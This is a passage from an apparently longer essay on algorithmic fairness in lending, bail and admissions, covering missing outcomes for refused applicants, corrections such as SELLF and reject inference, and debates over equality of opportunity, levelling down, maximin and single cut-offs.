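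- e_i is the predictor's average error among those people, in other words the predicted share of qualified people minus the true share.

The predictor adds r_i × e_i to the group's qualification rate, so the measured rate is

q_i = p_i + r_i × e_i

Measured accuracy, by contrast, is too low. If the predictor wrongly labels a refused person as qualified, a correct refusal counts as a mistake, so the measured accuracy is the true accuracy minus r_i × e_i.

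For the true positive rate, the number of qualified people with a loan is right, because the bank has seen them all repay. But it divides this number by q_i instead of p_i. The measured rate is

TPR_i × p_i/q_i = TPR_i × (1 − r_i × e_i/q_i)

Subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives the three formulas.

| Criterion | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| Qualification parity | Δ + (r_1 × e_1 − r_0 × e_0) |
| Accuracy parity | Δ − (r_1 × e_1 − r_0 × e_0) |
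| Equality of opportunity | TPR_1 × (1 − r_1 × e_1/q_1) − TPR_0 × (1 − r_0 × e_0/q_0) |

Suppose the predictor is right on average about group 1 but overstates the share of qualified people among the refused in group 0 by 0.10. This error raises group 0's estimated qualification rate by 0.66 × 0.10 = 0.066, which means 66 people who could not repay are counted as qualified.

| Criterion | Group 1 | Group 0 as measured | Measured gap | True gap |
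|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification parity | 0.600 | 0.366 | 0.234 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy parity | 0.720 | 0.654 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.800 | 180/366 = 0.492 | 0.308 | 0.20 |

The same prediction error thus makes the qualification gap look smaller and the opportunity gap look larger. An error in the other direction can hide the opportunity gap altogether. If the predictor labelled only 45 of the refused people in group 0 as qualified, instead of 120, the measured true positive rate would be 180/225 = 0.8, the same as in group 1.

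The predictor only has to get the share of qualified people among each group's rejected applicants right, though these are the people the bank knows least about. It can still mislabel individuals. If it wrongly labels 50 of a group's rejected applicants as qualified and another 50 as unqualified, the errors cancel and all three gaps are still correct.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Theorem 3.3 turns the formulas into conditions that guarantee a true gap of at most ω. For qualification parity and accuracy parity, there are two:

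|measured Δ| ≤ ω/2 and |r_1 × e_1 − r_0 × e_0| ≤ ω/2

The true gap cannot exceed the sum of the two left-hand sides, so it is at most ω. For equality of opportunity the conditions are stricter:

|measured Δ| ≤ (1 − v) × ω/2 and |r_1 × e_1/q_1 − r_0 × e_0/q_0| ≤ (1 − v) × ω/2

where v is the larger of the two values of r_i × e_i/q_i.

With a tolerance of 0.05 and an unbiased predictor for group 1, the bank's estimate of how many of the 660 applicants it refused in group 0 would repay could be off by at most 25 people. For equality of opportunity, it could be off by at most seven. The limit is smaller because equality of opportunity divides by q_i, so mislabelled people are counted as a share of the group's qualified members rather than of the whole group. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a lender that fails them may still be fair.

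Lenders can't check the conditions directly, because e_i is an error about people whose outcomes are missing. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from the applicants whom the lender accepted at some point during training, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. If one kind of applicant makes up 10% of the refused and 2% of the accepted, each accepted applicant of that kind counts five times. They then add a margin for sampling error, adapted from *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, to get an upper bound on e_i that holds with high probability. The margin shrinks as the number of accepted applicants grows, and widens as the refused become less like the accepted.

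The proof of Theorem 3.6 has a gap because it replaces the unknown error with the absolute value of this bound. An upper bound on e_i does not limit how negative e_i can be. For example, an error of −0.114 is below 0.005, but its absolute value is much larger than 0.005.

The predictor that finds only 45 qualified people among the refused in group 0 has an error of −75/660, or −0.114. If the bank estimates this error correctly and adds a margin of 0.119, the upper bound is 0.005. If the bound for group 1 is zero, the bank meets every condition of Theorem 3.6, because the measured gap in opportunity is also zero. The theorem then implies that the true gap is at most 0.05, but it is 0.20. With better data and a margin of 0.05, the bound would have been −0.064 and the bank would have failed the test, so in this case having worse information helps the bank pass.

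The fix looks simple. Applying the same argument to the opposite error, the true share minus the predicted share, gives a lower bound. The theorem holds if the larger of the two bounds' absolute values replaces the absolute value of the upper bound.

Even then, few lenders could use the theorem to certify anything. With a single feature, 100,000 accepted applicants in a group and 95% confidence, the margin in the full formula is at least 0.11. The bank needs the errors of both groups, weighted by their rejection rates, to total no more than 0.025. The theorem is more useful as a guide to why a lender should improve its predictor, refuse fewer people in groups it predicts badly, and avoid making the people it refuses too different from those it accepts.

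### Two assumptions

The reweighting works only if anyone the current policy might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier one, a condition statisticians call overlap. A fixed cut-off violates this condition. If the bank has never lent to anyone scoring below 600, no reweighting of its accepted applicants can represent those people.

Real lenders use such cut-offs. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender that required a credit score of at least 660. About 46% of the applications fell below this minimum and none of those led to a loan, so any estimate of how these applicants would have repaid is an extrapolation.

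The second assumption is that the decision is independent of qualification once the file and the group are known. It holds when software decides from the file alone. It fails if a loan officer also meets the applicants and notices something the file omits. Of two people with identical files, the officer accepts the one who seems more reliable, so accepted applicants repay more often than the refused ones would have. A predictor trained on accepted applicants then overstates how many of the refused are qualified. The error is larger in a group whose applicants the officer judges more by impression. Doctors create the same problem when they order tests because of something they noticed but did not record.

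### Tests in simulated lending, bail and school admission

Valdrighi and colleagues built a learning algorithm, SELLF, on these results. It penalises a policy when the measured gap exceeds half the tolerance of 0.05, and when the applicants the policy refuses differ too much from those it has accepted. They compared SELLF with a learner that optimised only for reward, three fairness methods that did not correct for missing outcomes, and a version of one of those methods that had access to the true outcomes. They also tested a version of SELLF that violated the overlap assumption by always refusing applicants whose acceptance probability fell below a threshold.

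The lending simulation starts from FICO scores for Black and white borrowers. Every lender begins with 1,000 units. The published rewards include this starting sum, but the table subtracts it to show only what each lender earned.

| Lender | Opportunity gap | Earned | Accuracy gap | Earned | Qualification gap | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38 | 625 | 0.04 | 625 | 0.42 | 607 |
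| ELBERT, a fairness method without correction | 0.30 | 630 | 0.53 | 90 | 0.42 | 628 |
| POCAR, with true outcomes | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | 418 | 0.42 | 557 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.07 | 618 | 0.42 | 611 |
| SELLF, without overlap | 0.05 | 326 | 0.02 | 627 | 0.42 | 484 |

The uncorrected methods had equality of opportunity gaps between 0.30 and 0.41, as one would expect if they always measured the gap as zero. SELLF reduced the gap to 0.03, but it earned 61% less than the reward-only lender. With the starting sum included, its reward was 23% lower, at 1,246 compared with 1,625.

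For accuracy parity, SELLF did worse than the lender that ignored fairness, and its gap exceeded the tolerance. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest this is because SELLF accepts more people to learn about them, including some who default. Aiming at accuracy among accepted applicants can also leave a large gap, as it did for ELBERT, whose gap was 0.53.

The qualification gap barely changed under any lender, including the one that saw every outcome. It started at 0.43 and then stayed at 0.42. In this simulation, a default lowers a borrower's score, and people with the lowest scores are more likely to default than to repay, so lending to more of them would not have made them better qualified.

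In the bail simulation, the two groups are African American and white defendants from the COMPAS data. A release that ends in a new offence loses nine times what a successful one earns. FOCOPS, one of the uncorrected methods, satisfied equality of opportunity with a gap of exactly zero because it released nobody, so the true positive rate was zero in both groups. It finished with the 1,000 units it started with. FOCOPS also released nobody when it aimed at accuracy parity, and its accuracy gap was 0.13, which equals the gap in qualification, as it always does when an institution refuses everyone. SELLF had an opportunity gap of 0.04 and an accuracy gap of 0.05.

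The school admission simulation uses records from the Brazilian exam described earlier.

| School | Opportunity gap | Accuracy gap | Qualification gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| FOCOPS | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| POCAR, with true outcomes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Here the qualification gap did narrow a little, because a place on the course raises a student's chance of passing later. FOCOPS fits the argument poorly, because it reduced the opportunity gap to 0.05 while earning as much as the reward-only school. SELLF's earnings beyond the starting sum were about a quarter lower.

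Small differences in these tables probably mean little. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method only once and then ran the trained policy ten times, so the published margins of error leave out variation between training runs, which can be considerable in this kind of learning. In lending, the method with access to the true outcomes had an accuracy gap of 0.08, twice that of the lender that ignored fairness. Better information is unlikely to have doubled the gap, so differences of a few points probably often come from the training run or the settings. The drop from 0.38 to 0.03 is too large to dismiss this way.

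### Lending to people in order to learn about them

A more direct remedy is to accept some applicants whom the bank would normally refuse. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* argued that a lender learning from its own decisions has to accept some applicants at random, or it may settle on a policy that is unprofitable and unfair.

Suppose the bank lends to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, 18 in group 1 and 33 in group 0. It can expect 12 of these 51 people to repay. With c at 0.5, the experiment lowers the bank's reward by 13.5, or 8%. In return, the bank gets an estimate that requires no assumption about how refused applicants resemble accepted ones and remains valid even if loan officers use information missing from the files.

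The estimate is rough, though. From 33 loans, the bank could say only that its true positive rate in group 0 is between about 0.46 and 0.85. With ten times as many applicants and the same 5%, the range would be about 0.55 to 0.66, which is enough to show that group 0 is worse off than group 1.

Exploration can harm borrowers as well as the bank. Of the 51 people given loans so that the bank can measure its own fairness, 39 are expected to default and end up with damaged credit records. Small loans would limit the harm. In bail decisions, exploration means releasing people whom a judge would have jailed. This benefits the defendants, but other people bear the risk of new offences. Exploration is easiest to justify in medicine, where an extra test is often only a small burden on the patient.

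SELLF explores in a more targeted way, and in its own tests both too little and too much exploration caused problems. With no penalty for refusing unfamiliar people, a single accepted applicant from the disadvantaged group could count more than 150 times in the estimates. With too strong a penalty, the lender accepted too many people and had the largest true accuracy gap of all the settings.

A lender with several loan officers may not need to experiment. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using the records of the most lenient decision-makers, who accept many people their colleagues would refuse. This works only if applicants reach the officers more or less at random, and the records still contain no outcomes for applicants whom even the most lenient officer turns down.

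### Corrections that use existing records

Banks have long used their own files to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. It concludes that the data do not identify what the correction is meant to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall (the share of actual positives that a model finds) collapses, a failure that an auditor who checked only accuracy would miss.

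*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reviews more principled statistical tools for missing data. The most popular are "doubly robust" estimators, which combine a predictor with reweighting and give the right answer if either part is correct. But they too require every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance.

This limits SELLF as well. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) say that their earlier method cannot handle decisions made with a fixed cut-off. They also show how badly a lender with a cut-off can go wrong by retraining only on accepted applicants. Suppose everyone would repay, but the lender accepts only the tenth of applicants who have a certain feature. All its borrowers repay, so each retraining strengthens its belief that the feature predicts repayment. It never discovers that the other nine tenths would have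 repaid too.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead estimate a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying. If similar applicants have similar chances, the outcomes of accepted applicants limit what is plausible for the refused applicants closest to them, and the lender plans for the worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation, the average range for refused applicants narrowed to about 0.16 to 0.24, and the resulting policy came closer than any alternative to one trained on every outcome. A doubly robust method failed completely in the same test. However, the lender has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to a similar one. Under a fixed cut-off, this cannot be estimated from accepted applicants alone, so the researchers used a small set of random acceptances, which means the method still needs some exploration. The fairness test used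 demographic parity, so it does not show how well the three criteria compared here would fare.

Mansouri represents the missing knowledge with a single number, Γ, which limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between refused and accepted applicants with the same file. The odds are equal if Γ is 1, while a Γ of 2 means the odds for refused applicants can be anywhere from half to twice the odds for accepted applicants.

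To apply the same idea to the bank, suppose that accepted people with files like those of the refused repay 33% of the time in group 1 and 18% of the time in group 0. The gap in opportunity is then 0.20 if Γ is 1, but could be anything from about zero to 0.40 if Γ is 2. So whether the bank treats qualified people unequally depends on whether the files leave out something that could double or halve the odds of repayment, which the bank can't determine from its records.

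Ignoring this uncertainty can lead to wrong conclusions, as a test on loans with known outcomes shows. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that made the true Γ equal to 3, and then compared two predictive models to see which made the smaller errors in its worst cases. Assuming a Γ of 1 produced an answer in all 120 comparisons, but 16 of the answers were wrong. Using the true value produced an answer in only 37 comparisons, all of them correct.

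A lender can sometimes find out a refused applicant's outcome, for example by checking whether the applicant repaid a similar loan elsewhere. It makes sense to look up the cases that would narrow the range most. In the same data, recovering 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the uncertainty when Mansouri chose the cases this way, and 16% when he chose them at random. Choosing them by three other plausible rules, including one that picked the cases where the model's predictions were least certain, removed none. The measure was again the size of a model's worst errors, so a lender interested in the opportunity gap would need to rank the cases differently.

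These uncertainties have legal consequences. Under American employment law, a selection method that disproportionately harms one group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that using data from accepted applicants alone can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether such an alternative exists. They also show that in some cases they can construct a policy that is more accurate for both groups and no less equal in its acceptance rates, whatever the refused applicants would have done. This result requires no assumptions about the missing outcomes, but it applies to demographic parity. They have to make two assumptions to cover other criteria such as equality of opportunity: overlap, and that refused and accepted applicants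 with the same file have the same chance of being qualified.

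## Objections to equal expected utility as the standard

Even a lender that knew every outcome could close a gap without helping anyone. In simulated bail decisions, one method that Valdrighi and colleagues tested closed the gap by releasing nobody. Most cases are less obvious. The bank in the running example lends to more of the creditworthy people in group 0 but fewer of those in group 1 when it uses the most profitable cut-offs for equality of opportunity, which are 0.40 for group 0 and 0.57 for group 1.

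### Levelling down

The table compares four policies by the share of qualified people who get a loan.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap | Bank's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present cut-offs | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 170 |
| Random refusals in group 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 130 |
| Equality of opportunity at the most profitable cut-offs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 161.5 |
| Lower cut-off for group 0 only | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 165.5 |

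Lowering the cut-off only for group 0 gives loans to 54 more creditworthy people in group 1 than the most profitable equal policy does, takes nothing from group 0 and earns the bank 4 more. Yet it fails the standard at a tolerance of 0.05, while random refusals, which help nobody, pass. Baumann and colleagues cite a finding by Hu and Chen that enforcing equality can leave every group worse off.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. On this view, random refusals are better in one respect but worse overall, so no egalitarian has to recommend them. That is a good defence of equality as a value, but a bank that treats a zero gap in expected utility as the whole test of fairness cannot weigh equality against other values.

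Levelling down can also help the worse-off group when people compete. If borrowers from both groups bid for the same houses, fewer loans to group 1 mean lower prices for group 0. The formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes each person's utility depends only on their own qualification and the decision about them.

### Maximin, priority and sufficiency

Baumann and colleagues still use each group's average utility, μ_i, but offer other patterns of justice in place of equality. Here μ_worst is the average utility of the worse-off group, and μ_better is that of the other group.

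- Maximin requires a policy that makes μ_worst as high as any available policy can. It comes from John Rawls, who accepted inequalities that benefit the worst off.
- Priority to the worse off requires the policy with the highest value of k × μ_worst + μ_better, where k is greater than 1. As k grows, this approaches maximin.
- Sufficiency requires every μ_i to reach a threshold t, and permits any inequality above it.

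In the table, lowering the cut-off for group 0 only scores highest under priority with k = 2, at 2 × 0.71 + 0.80 = 2.22. The most profitable equal policy scores 2.13, the present policy 2.00 and random refusals 1.80. Under sufficiency with a threshold of 0.7, the present policy and random refusals fail. All four policies meet a threshold of 0.6, so a low threshold does not prevent levelling down.

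Maximin ranks the two policies with a rate of 0.71 in group 0 equally, even though one of them is better for group 1. If the bank must earn at least 161.5, it can keep the cut-off of 0.50 for group 1 and spend the 4 it saves on riskier loans in group 0. It could then lend to roughly 12 more qualified people in group 0, raising the rate there to about 0.75. Maximin favours this policy over the other two, and both groups would do better under it than under equality of opportunity, at the same cost to the bank.

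Without the floor on the bank's reward, maximin would require a loan for every applicant, because the weights for equality of opportunity exclude the bank's losses and whatever happens to people who default. Choosing a pattern of justice therefore also means deciding how much an institution must sacrifice.

Baumann and colleagues also suggest combining patterns by requiring equal utilities as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. (The printed sentence has "better off", but that would allow levelling down, which they want to rule out.) Under this rule, the bank would have to raise the rate in group 0 to 0.80 and, with its present scores, would lose money on that group as a whole.

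Like equality, these patterns compare group averages, so they do not account for a poor applicant in a prosperous group. The priority formula also gives a group of ten people the same weight as a group of ten thousand. Some theories of justice do not fit the framework. Baumann and colleagues mention Robert Nozick's, under which any distribution is just if people fairly acquired and exchanged what they own.

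### Does parity follow from social welfare?

Economists often judge a policy by a social welfare function, which combines everyone's utility into one number. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask when the best policy by such a function would also equalize rates between groups. They use a family of functions called alpha fairness:

W = Σ u_i^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or Σ log u_i if α = 1

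Here u_i is the utility of person i, and α sets how much extra weight worse-off people receive. At α = 0, only the total counts. As α grows without limit, the function approaches maximin. Suppose a lender has one loan left, which would raise one applicant's utility from 1 to 2 or another's from 4 to 6. The total rises more if the better-off applicant gets the loan. At α = 1, the function increases more if the worse-off applicant gets it, because log 2 − log 1 = 0.69 is greater than log 6 − log 4 = 0.41.

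In Chen and colleagues' model, a decision-maker accepts a fixed share of all applicants, and members of a protected group start with lower utility. In one scenario, they also gain somewhat less from acceptance. With 60% of all applicants accepted, the best policy has equal acceptance rates when α is 0.833. At α = 1, the most widely used version, it accepts a larger share of the protected group than of other applicants. Demographic parity may therefore result in too few acceptances for a disadvantaged group.

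Demographic parity can also require too much. In another scenario, acceptance harms a third of the protected group, as when a failed mortgage ends in eviction. If the lender accepts 80% of all applicants, no value of α leads to demographic parity, because parity would require loans that hurt the people who receive them.

Chen and colleagues are less favourable to equality of opportunity, which they call equalized odds. When there are fewer places than qualified people, it generally corresponds to a lower α, and so to less concern for the worse off, than demographic parity does. When there are exactly as many places as qualified people, it holds only if the decision-maker accepts all the qualified people and nobody else. They conclude that in this case equalized odds reflects no concern for fairness beyond accuracy.

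This conclusion depends on their assumption that, within each group, every qualified person ranks above every unqualified one. Real lenders cannot rank people this accurately. Under equality of opportunity, the bank accepts 955 people when 900 are qualified, and still refuses 29% of the qualified. The criterion determines how those mistakes are divided between the groups, an issue that does not arise in the model.

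### What a default does to the borrower

Equality of opportunity does not count defaults, and accuracy parity counts a default as no worse for the applicant than a wrongful refusal. Suppose that a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower, a default −1 and a refusal 0, like the changes in credit score that Valdrighi and colleagues simulated. The average utility is then 0.32 in group 1 and 0.02 in group 0, and none of the three criteria measures this gap. The gap in qualification rates is also 0.30, but only because the bank makes the same number of each kind of mistake in both groups. If the bank refused everybody, the qualification rates would still differ even though the average utility would be zero in both groups.

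These weights also change which policy is best for applicants. Someone who will repay with probability α can expect to gain 2α − 1 from a loan, which is positive when α is above one half. The bank's present cut-off of 0.50 therefore gives each group the highest average utility that any policy based on the files can achieve. Moving to the cut-offs for equality of opportunity would lower the average slightly in both groups, from 0.32 to 0.312 in group 1 and from 0.02 to 0.011 in group 0.

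Equalizing these utilities would be far worse, because group 0 cannot rise above 0.02 and group 1 would have to come down to it. The bank could do this by lending to only a random sixteenth of the people it now accepts in group 1. Of those still given loans, 30 would repay and 10 would default. The formula therefore still leads to levelling down, even with better weights. The present policy satisfies maximin despite its gap of 0.30, and the way to help group 0 is to get better information or make defaults less harmful.

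The gap also doesn't show whether anyone benefits. If a default lowers the borrower's utility by 2 instead of 1, the averages become 0.16 and −0.14. The gap is still 0.30, but group 0 would now be better off without the bank. Sufficiency with a threshold of zero detects this change.

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, work through two cases with money as the measure of utility. In the first, a household wants a mortgage for a house that costs 300,000. After ten years, it has 310,000 if it repays, 160,000 if it defaults and 190,000 if the bank refused it. The bank accepts 80% of each group, but 95% of borrowers in the standard group repay, compared with 90% in the protected group. Despite equal acceptance rates, the protected group is worse off by

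(310,000 − 160,000) × (0.76 − 0.72) = 6,000 per applicant

On these figures, a mortgage is worth having for anyone with more than a 20% chance of repaying. The bank could therefore close the gap by accepting about 86% of the protected group, if the additional borrowers also repaid 90% of the time.

In the second case, raising the protected group's acceptance rate cannot close the gap. A degree is worth 170,000, while dropping out and being turned away are both worth nothing. A university admits 80% of each group, and 90% of admitted students in the standard group finish, compared with 70% in the protected group. The gap in expected utility is 27,200 per applicant. Even if the university admitted everyone in the protected group, a gap of 3,400 would remain, so it would have to help more of those students finish.

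Fadina and Schmidt also prove that groups with almost identical probabilities of each outcome can have an arbitrarily large gap in utility if utilities can grow without limit. They give a more useful bound for limited utilities. If the shares of correct acceptances, correct refusals and all acceptances each differ between groups by at most ε, and the relevant differences in utility are at most K, the disadvantage is at most 3εK. With ε = 0.05 and K = $1,000, the maximum is $150 per applicant.

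The best argument for crude weights is that people can check the result. Once they have the missing outcomes, an applicant, a bank and a regulator can agree on how many creditworthy people got loans, but they may never agree on how much a default harms a family. Baumann and colleagues concede that utilities are hard to define in practice. A lender could also choose weights that make its existing policy look fair. These are good reasons to keep simple rates for an audit, but they do not justify ignoring defaults when deciding whom to lend to.

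### One cut-off and unequal error rates

A more fundamental criticism is that error rates are the wrong thing to compare. The bank's true positive rates differ by 0.20 between the groups, although it applies the same cut-off of 0.50 to both. In either group, an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying gets a loan, and one with a 45% chance does not. The rates differ because more of the creditworthy people in group 1 score well above the cut-off.

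In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that popular fairness criteria typically lead to worse policies than an institution could otherwise choose. Part of their case rests on what economists call inframarginality. Whether an institution holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off. Error rates also count people far from the cut-off, so they vary with the spread of risk in each group.

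Diabetes screening is one example. In the data used, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes, and a test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. This cut-off selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it selects 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would be tested when their risk is too low to justify it.

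Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this conflict is the normal case. Their Theorem 9 assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits, that the institution can accept any number of people, and that the best cut-off lies strictly between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each group's risk has a density, so no cluster of people shares exactly the same risk. Under these assumptions, for almost every pair of risk distributions, no policy that maximizes utility satisfies demographic parity or has equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that a pair drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

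The theorem also applies to equality of opportunity, because equal false positive rates become equal true positive rates if "qualified" means having no diabetes and "accepted" means being spared the test. Accuracy parity belongs to the same family of criteria, although it is not named in the theorem. Qualification parity is unaffected because it does not depend on any cut-off.

Almost any two measurements are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the theorem alone does not show that the gaps are large. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their criticism also applies to approximate equality, and the diabetes gap of 12 percentage points supports them. But an institution needs its own data to determine how much it must give up to meet a reasonable tolerance.

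The argument is strongest in cases like screening, where the cut-off that is best overall is also best for each patient. A bank's most profitable cut-off may not be best for borrowers. On Fadina and Schmidt's figures, many people a cautious bank refuses would gain from a mortgage. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper with the same title, acknowledge that the bank's best cut-off may differ from society's. They maintain that a single cut-off is still best once society has settled the trade-off, so a bank that is too cautious should lower its cut-off for everyone.

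### Is a single cut-off fair?

A single cut-off can be unfair when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. COMPAS does not use gender to calculate its scores, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with 65% of men. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be stricter with women.

Scores that are correct on average can also be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black people, many of whom live in ZIP codes with high default rates. The bank scores applicants by ZIP code alone, ignoring their individual records. If Black and white people in the same ZIP code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can apply one cut-off to everybody.

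The bank in the running example could do something similar by giving everyone in group 0 a score of 0.30, the group's average. It would then refuse all 1,000 people in the group, including the 180 creditworthy people it now accepts. The group's true positive rate would fall to zero, compared with 0.80 in group 1. This policy would violate equality of opportunity but pass a check for a single cut-off and calibrated scores.

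Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates also gives institutions a reason to collect better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel found a case where it gives them a reason to use worse information. In data from Broward County, risk scores for violent crime were about as informative for Black defendants as for white ones (AUC 0.76 and 0.75), yet Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Making the scores for Black defendants less informative lowered that rate, but it matched the white rate only when the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

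Separate cut-offs also have drawbacks. If society would detain defendants with at least a 25% risk of violent crime, the most efficient way to equalize false positive rates in Broward County is to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The printed text swaps these two figures, as is clear from its discussion of who is treated too strictly.) The rule is then too strict for white defendants and too lenient for Black defendants, which puts Black communities at greater risk if most victims of violent crime live in the same community as the offender.

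An error rate can also improve without helping the people it is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences, mostly among Black people. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them. The false positive rate for Black defendants then falls, even though the policy harms their community. The bank could similarly raise its true positive rate in group 0 to 480/600 = 0.80 by advertising to 300 very safe borrowers in that group and lending to them all. This would close the gap, but the same 120 creditworthy people would still go without a loan.

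A bill proposed in Idaho in 2019, which never became law, would have required courts' pretrial risk assessments to have equal error rates across groups. Unequal error rates are a good reason to examine a score, its data and its cut-off, but if that examination finds no fault, a legal duty to equalize the rates could force a court to make worse decisions.

### Policies that are worse on every goal

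A defender of parity could reply that people disagree about what an institution should maximize, and that a fairness criterion can settle the disagreement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues answer with a simulation of university admissions. One million people apply, and the university can admit a quarter of them. Applicants from a target group have had fewer educational opportunities and have lower test scores on average. The admissions committee wants an academically strong class, measured by applicants' estimated chances of graduating, and many students from the target group. Its members disagree about how to balance these goals.

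The researchers tested five causal fairness criteria. One of them, counterfactual equalized odds, is equalized odds with "qualified" defined as "would graduate if admitted". For every policy that satisfied any of the five, they found another that every committee member would prefer, because it admitted a stronger class and more students from the target group without adding places.

Theorem 17 generalizes this result for counterfactual equalized odds and two other criteria, on these conditions:

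- Everyone who judges the policy agrees about which applicants are worth admitting at all and about how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to trade one group off against the other.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, with no cluster of applicants at exactly the same value.
- Each group has some applicants who are worth admitting.

For almost every distribution of features and outcomes, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds within the available places is then "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that everyone would prefer some other policy that also fits within those places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* had already shown that causal criteria almost always lead to dominated policies.

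An efficient policy generally cannot give two groups both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates while filling a fixed number of places. It uses one cut-off per group, so there are two to choose. Filling the places determines one cut-off once the other is set, and requiring equal true positive rates determines the other. No cut-off is then left to adjust to make the true negative rates equal too.

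The theorem does not rule out equality of opportunity, which imposes only one condition, equal true positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point about demographic parity and equal false positive rates, which also impose one condition each. If the bank had money for only 955 loans, its cut-offs of 0.57 and 0.40 would be efficient, since another loan to group 0 would mean one fewer for group 1. If money is not scarce, lowering the cut-off for group 0 only is better for the bank and for qualified applicants. Whether equality of opportunity is wasteful therefore depends partly on whether lending more to one group means lending less to the other.

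As the theorem predicts, the bank does not meet equalized odds exactly at those cut-offs, but it misses by less than one percentage point, so it would meet the criterion if a one-point difference were allowed.

The standard also faces a moral objection, because the theorem assumes that only goals such as a strong and diverse class matter. Someone who believes that equally qualified applicants have a right to equal chances would not give up that right for a better class, just as a court would not convict an innocent person to reduce crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that one might favour a fair process on principle, but complain that supporters of the mathematical criteria have often not explained the ethical basis for them. Equality of opportunity has such a basis in the idea that creditworthy people should share the risk of wrongful refusal equally, but it is harder to think of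 a right that would support accuracy parity.

### People with coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden challenges even this basis. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people divided between two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its bias. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance of heads is above one half. It applies the same rule to everyone, regardless of room, and uses the best possible information. Hedden argues that such predictions are perfectly fair.

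Suitable coins reproduce the bank's figures exactly. In room 1, 640 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 360 have coins with a 33% chance. In room 0, 340 people have coins with a 53% chance and 660 have coins with an 18% chance. If the coins land as expected, 600 people in room 1 and 300 in room 0 get heads. The predictor correctly predicts heads for 480 of the 600 and 180 of the 300, so the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60. Nobody in room 0 seems to have a complaint against the predictor, so equal true positive rates cannot be necessary for fair prediction.

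Accuracy is 0.72 in both rooms, but it can also differ between them if the coins are different. Suppose half the coins in room 1 have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in room 0 the chances are 60% and 40%. Half the people in each room have a coin that is more likely to land heads, yet the predictor's expected accuracy is 90% in room 1 and 60% in room 0.

The argument therefore applies to both accuracy parity and equality of opportunity. The first pair of rooms also violates qualification parity, again through no fault of the predictor, although qualification parity is not a property of predictions. Hedden thinks that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. His claim concerns only the predictions, so it leaves open whether people use them justly and whether the coins were handed out fairly.

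Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People Are Not Coins* that predictions about people are usually based on data about other people. A coin's label describes that coin, but a bank's estimate that an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying describes how often similar people repaid. Viganò and colleagues see a moral difference between judging someone on their own data and judging them on data about others, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for loans.

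This difference can matter when the labels are less informative in one room. Suppose both rooms have 50 coins with a 90% chance of heads and 50 with a 10% chance. The labels in room 1 are exact, but every label in room 0 gives the batch average of 50%. The predictor finds 45 of the 50 people who get heads in room 1 and none of the 50 in room 0. The scores are still calibrated, and the same rule applies to everyone. If somebody could easily have made better labels for room 0, the people there have a real complaint, and unequal true positive rates reveal it.

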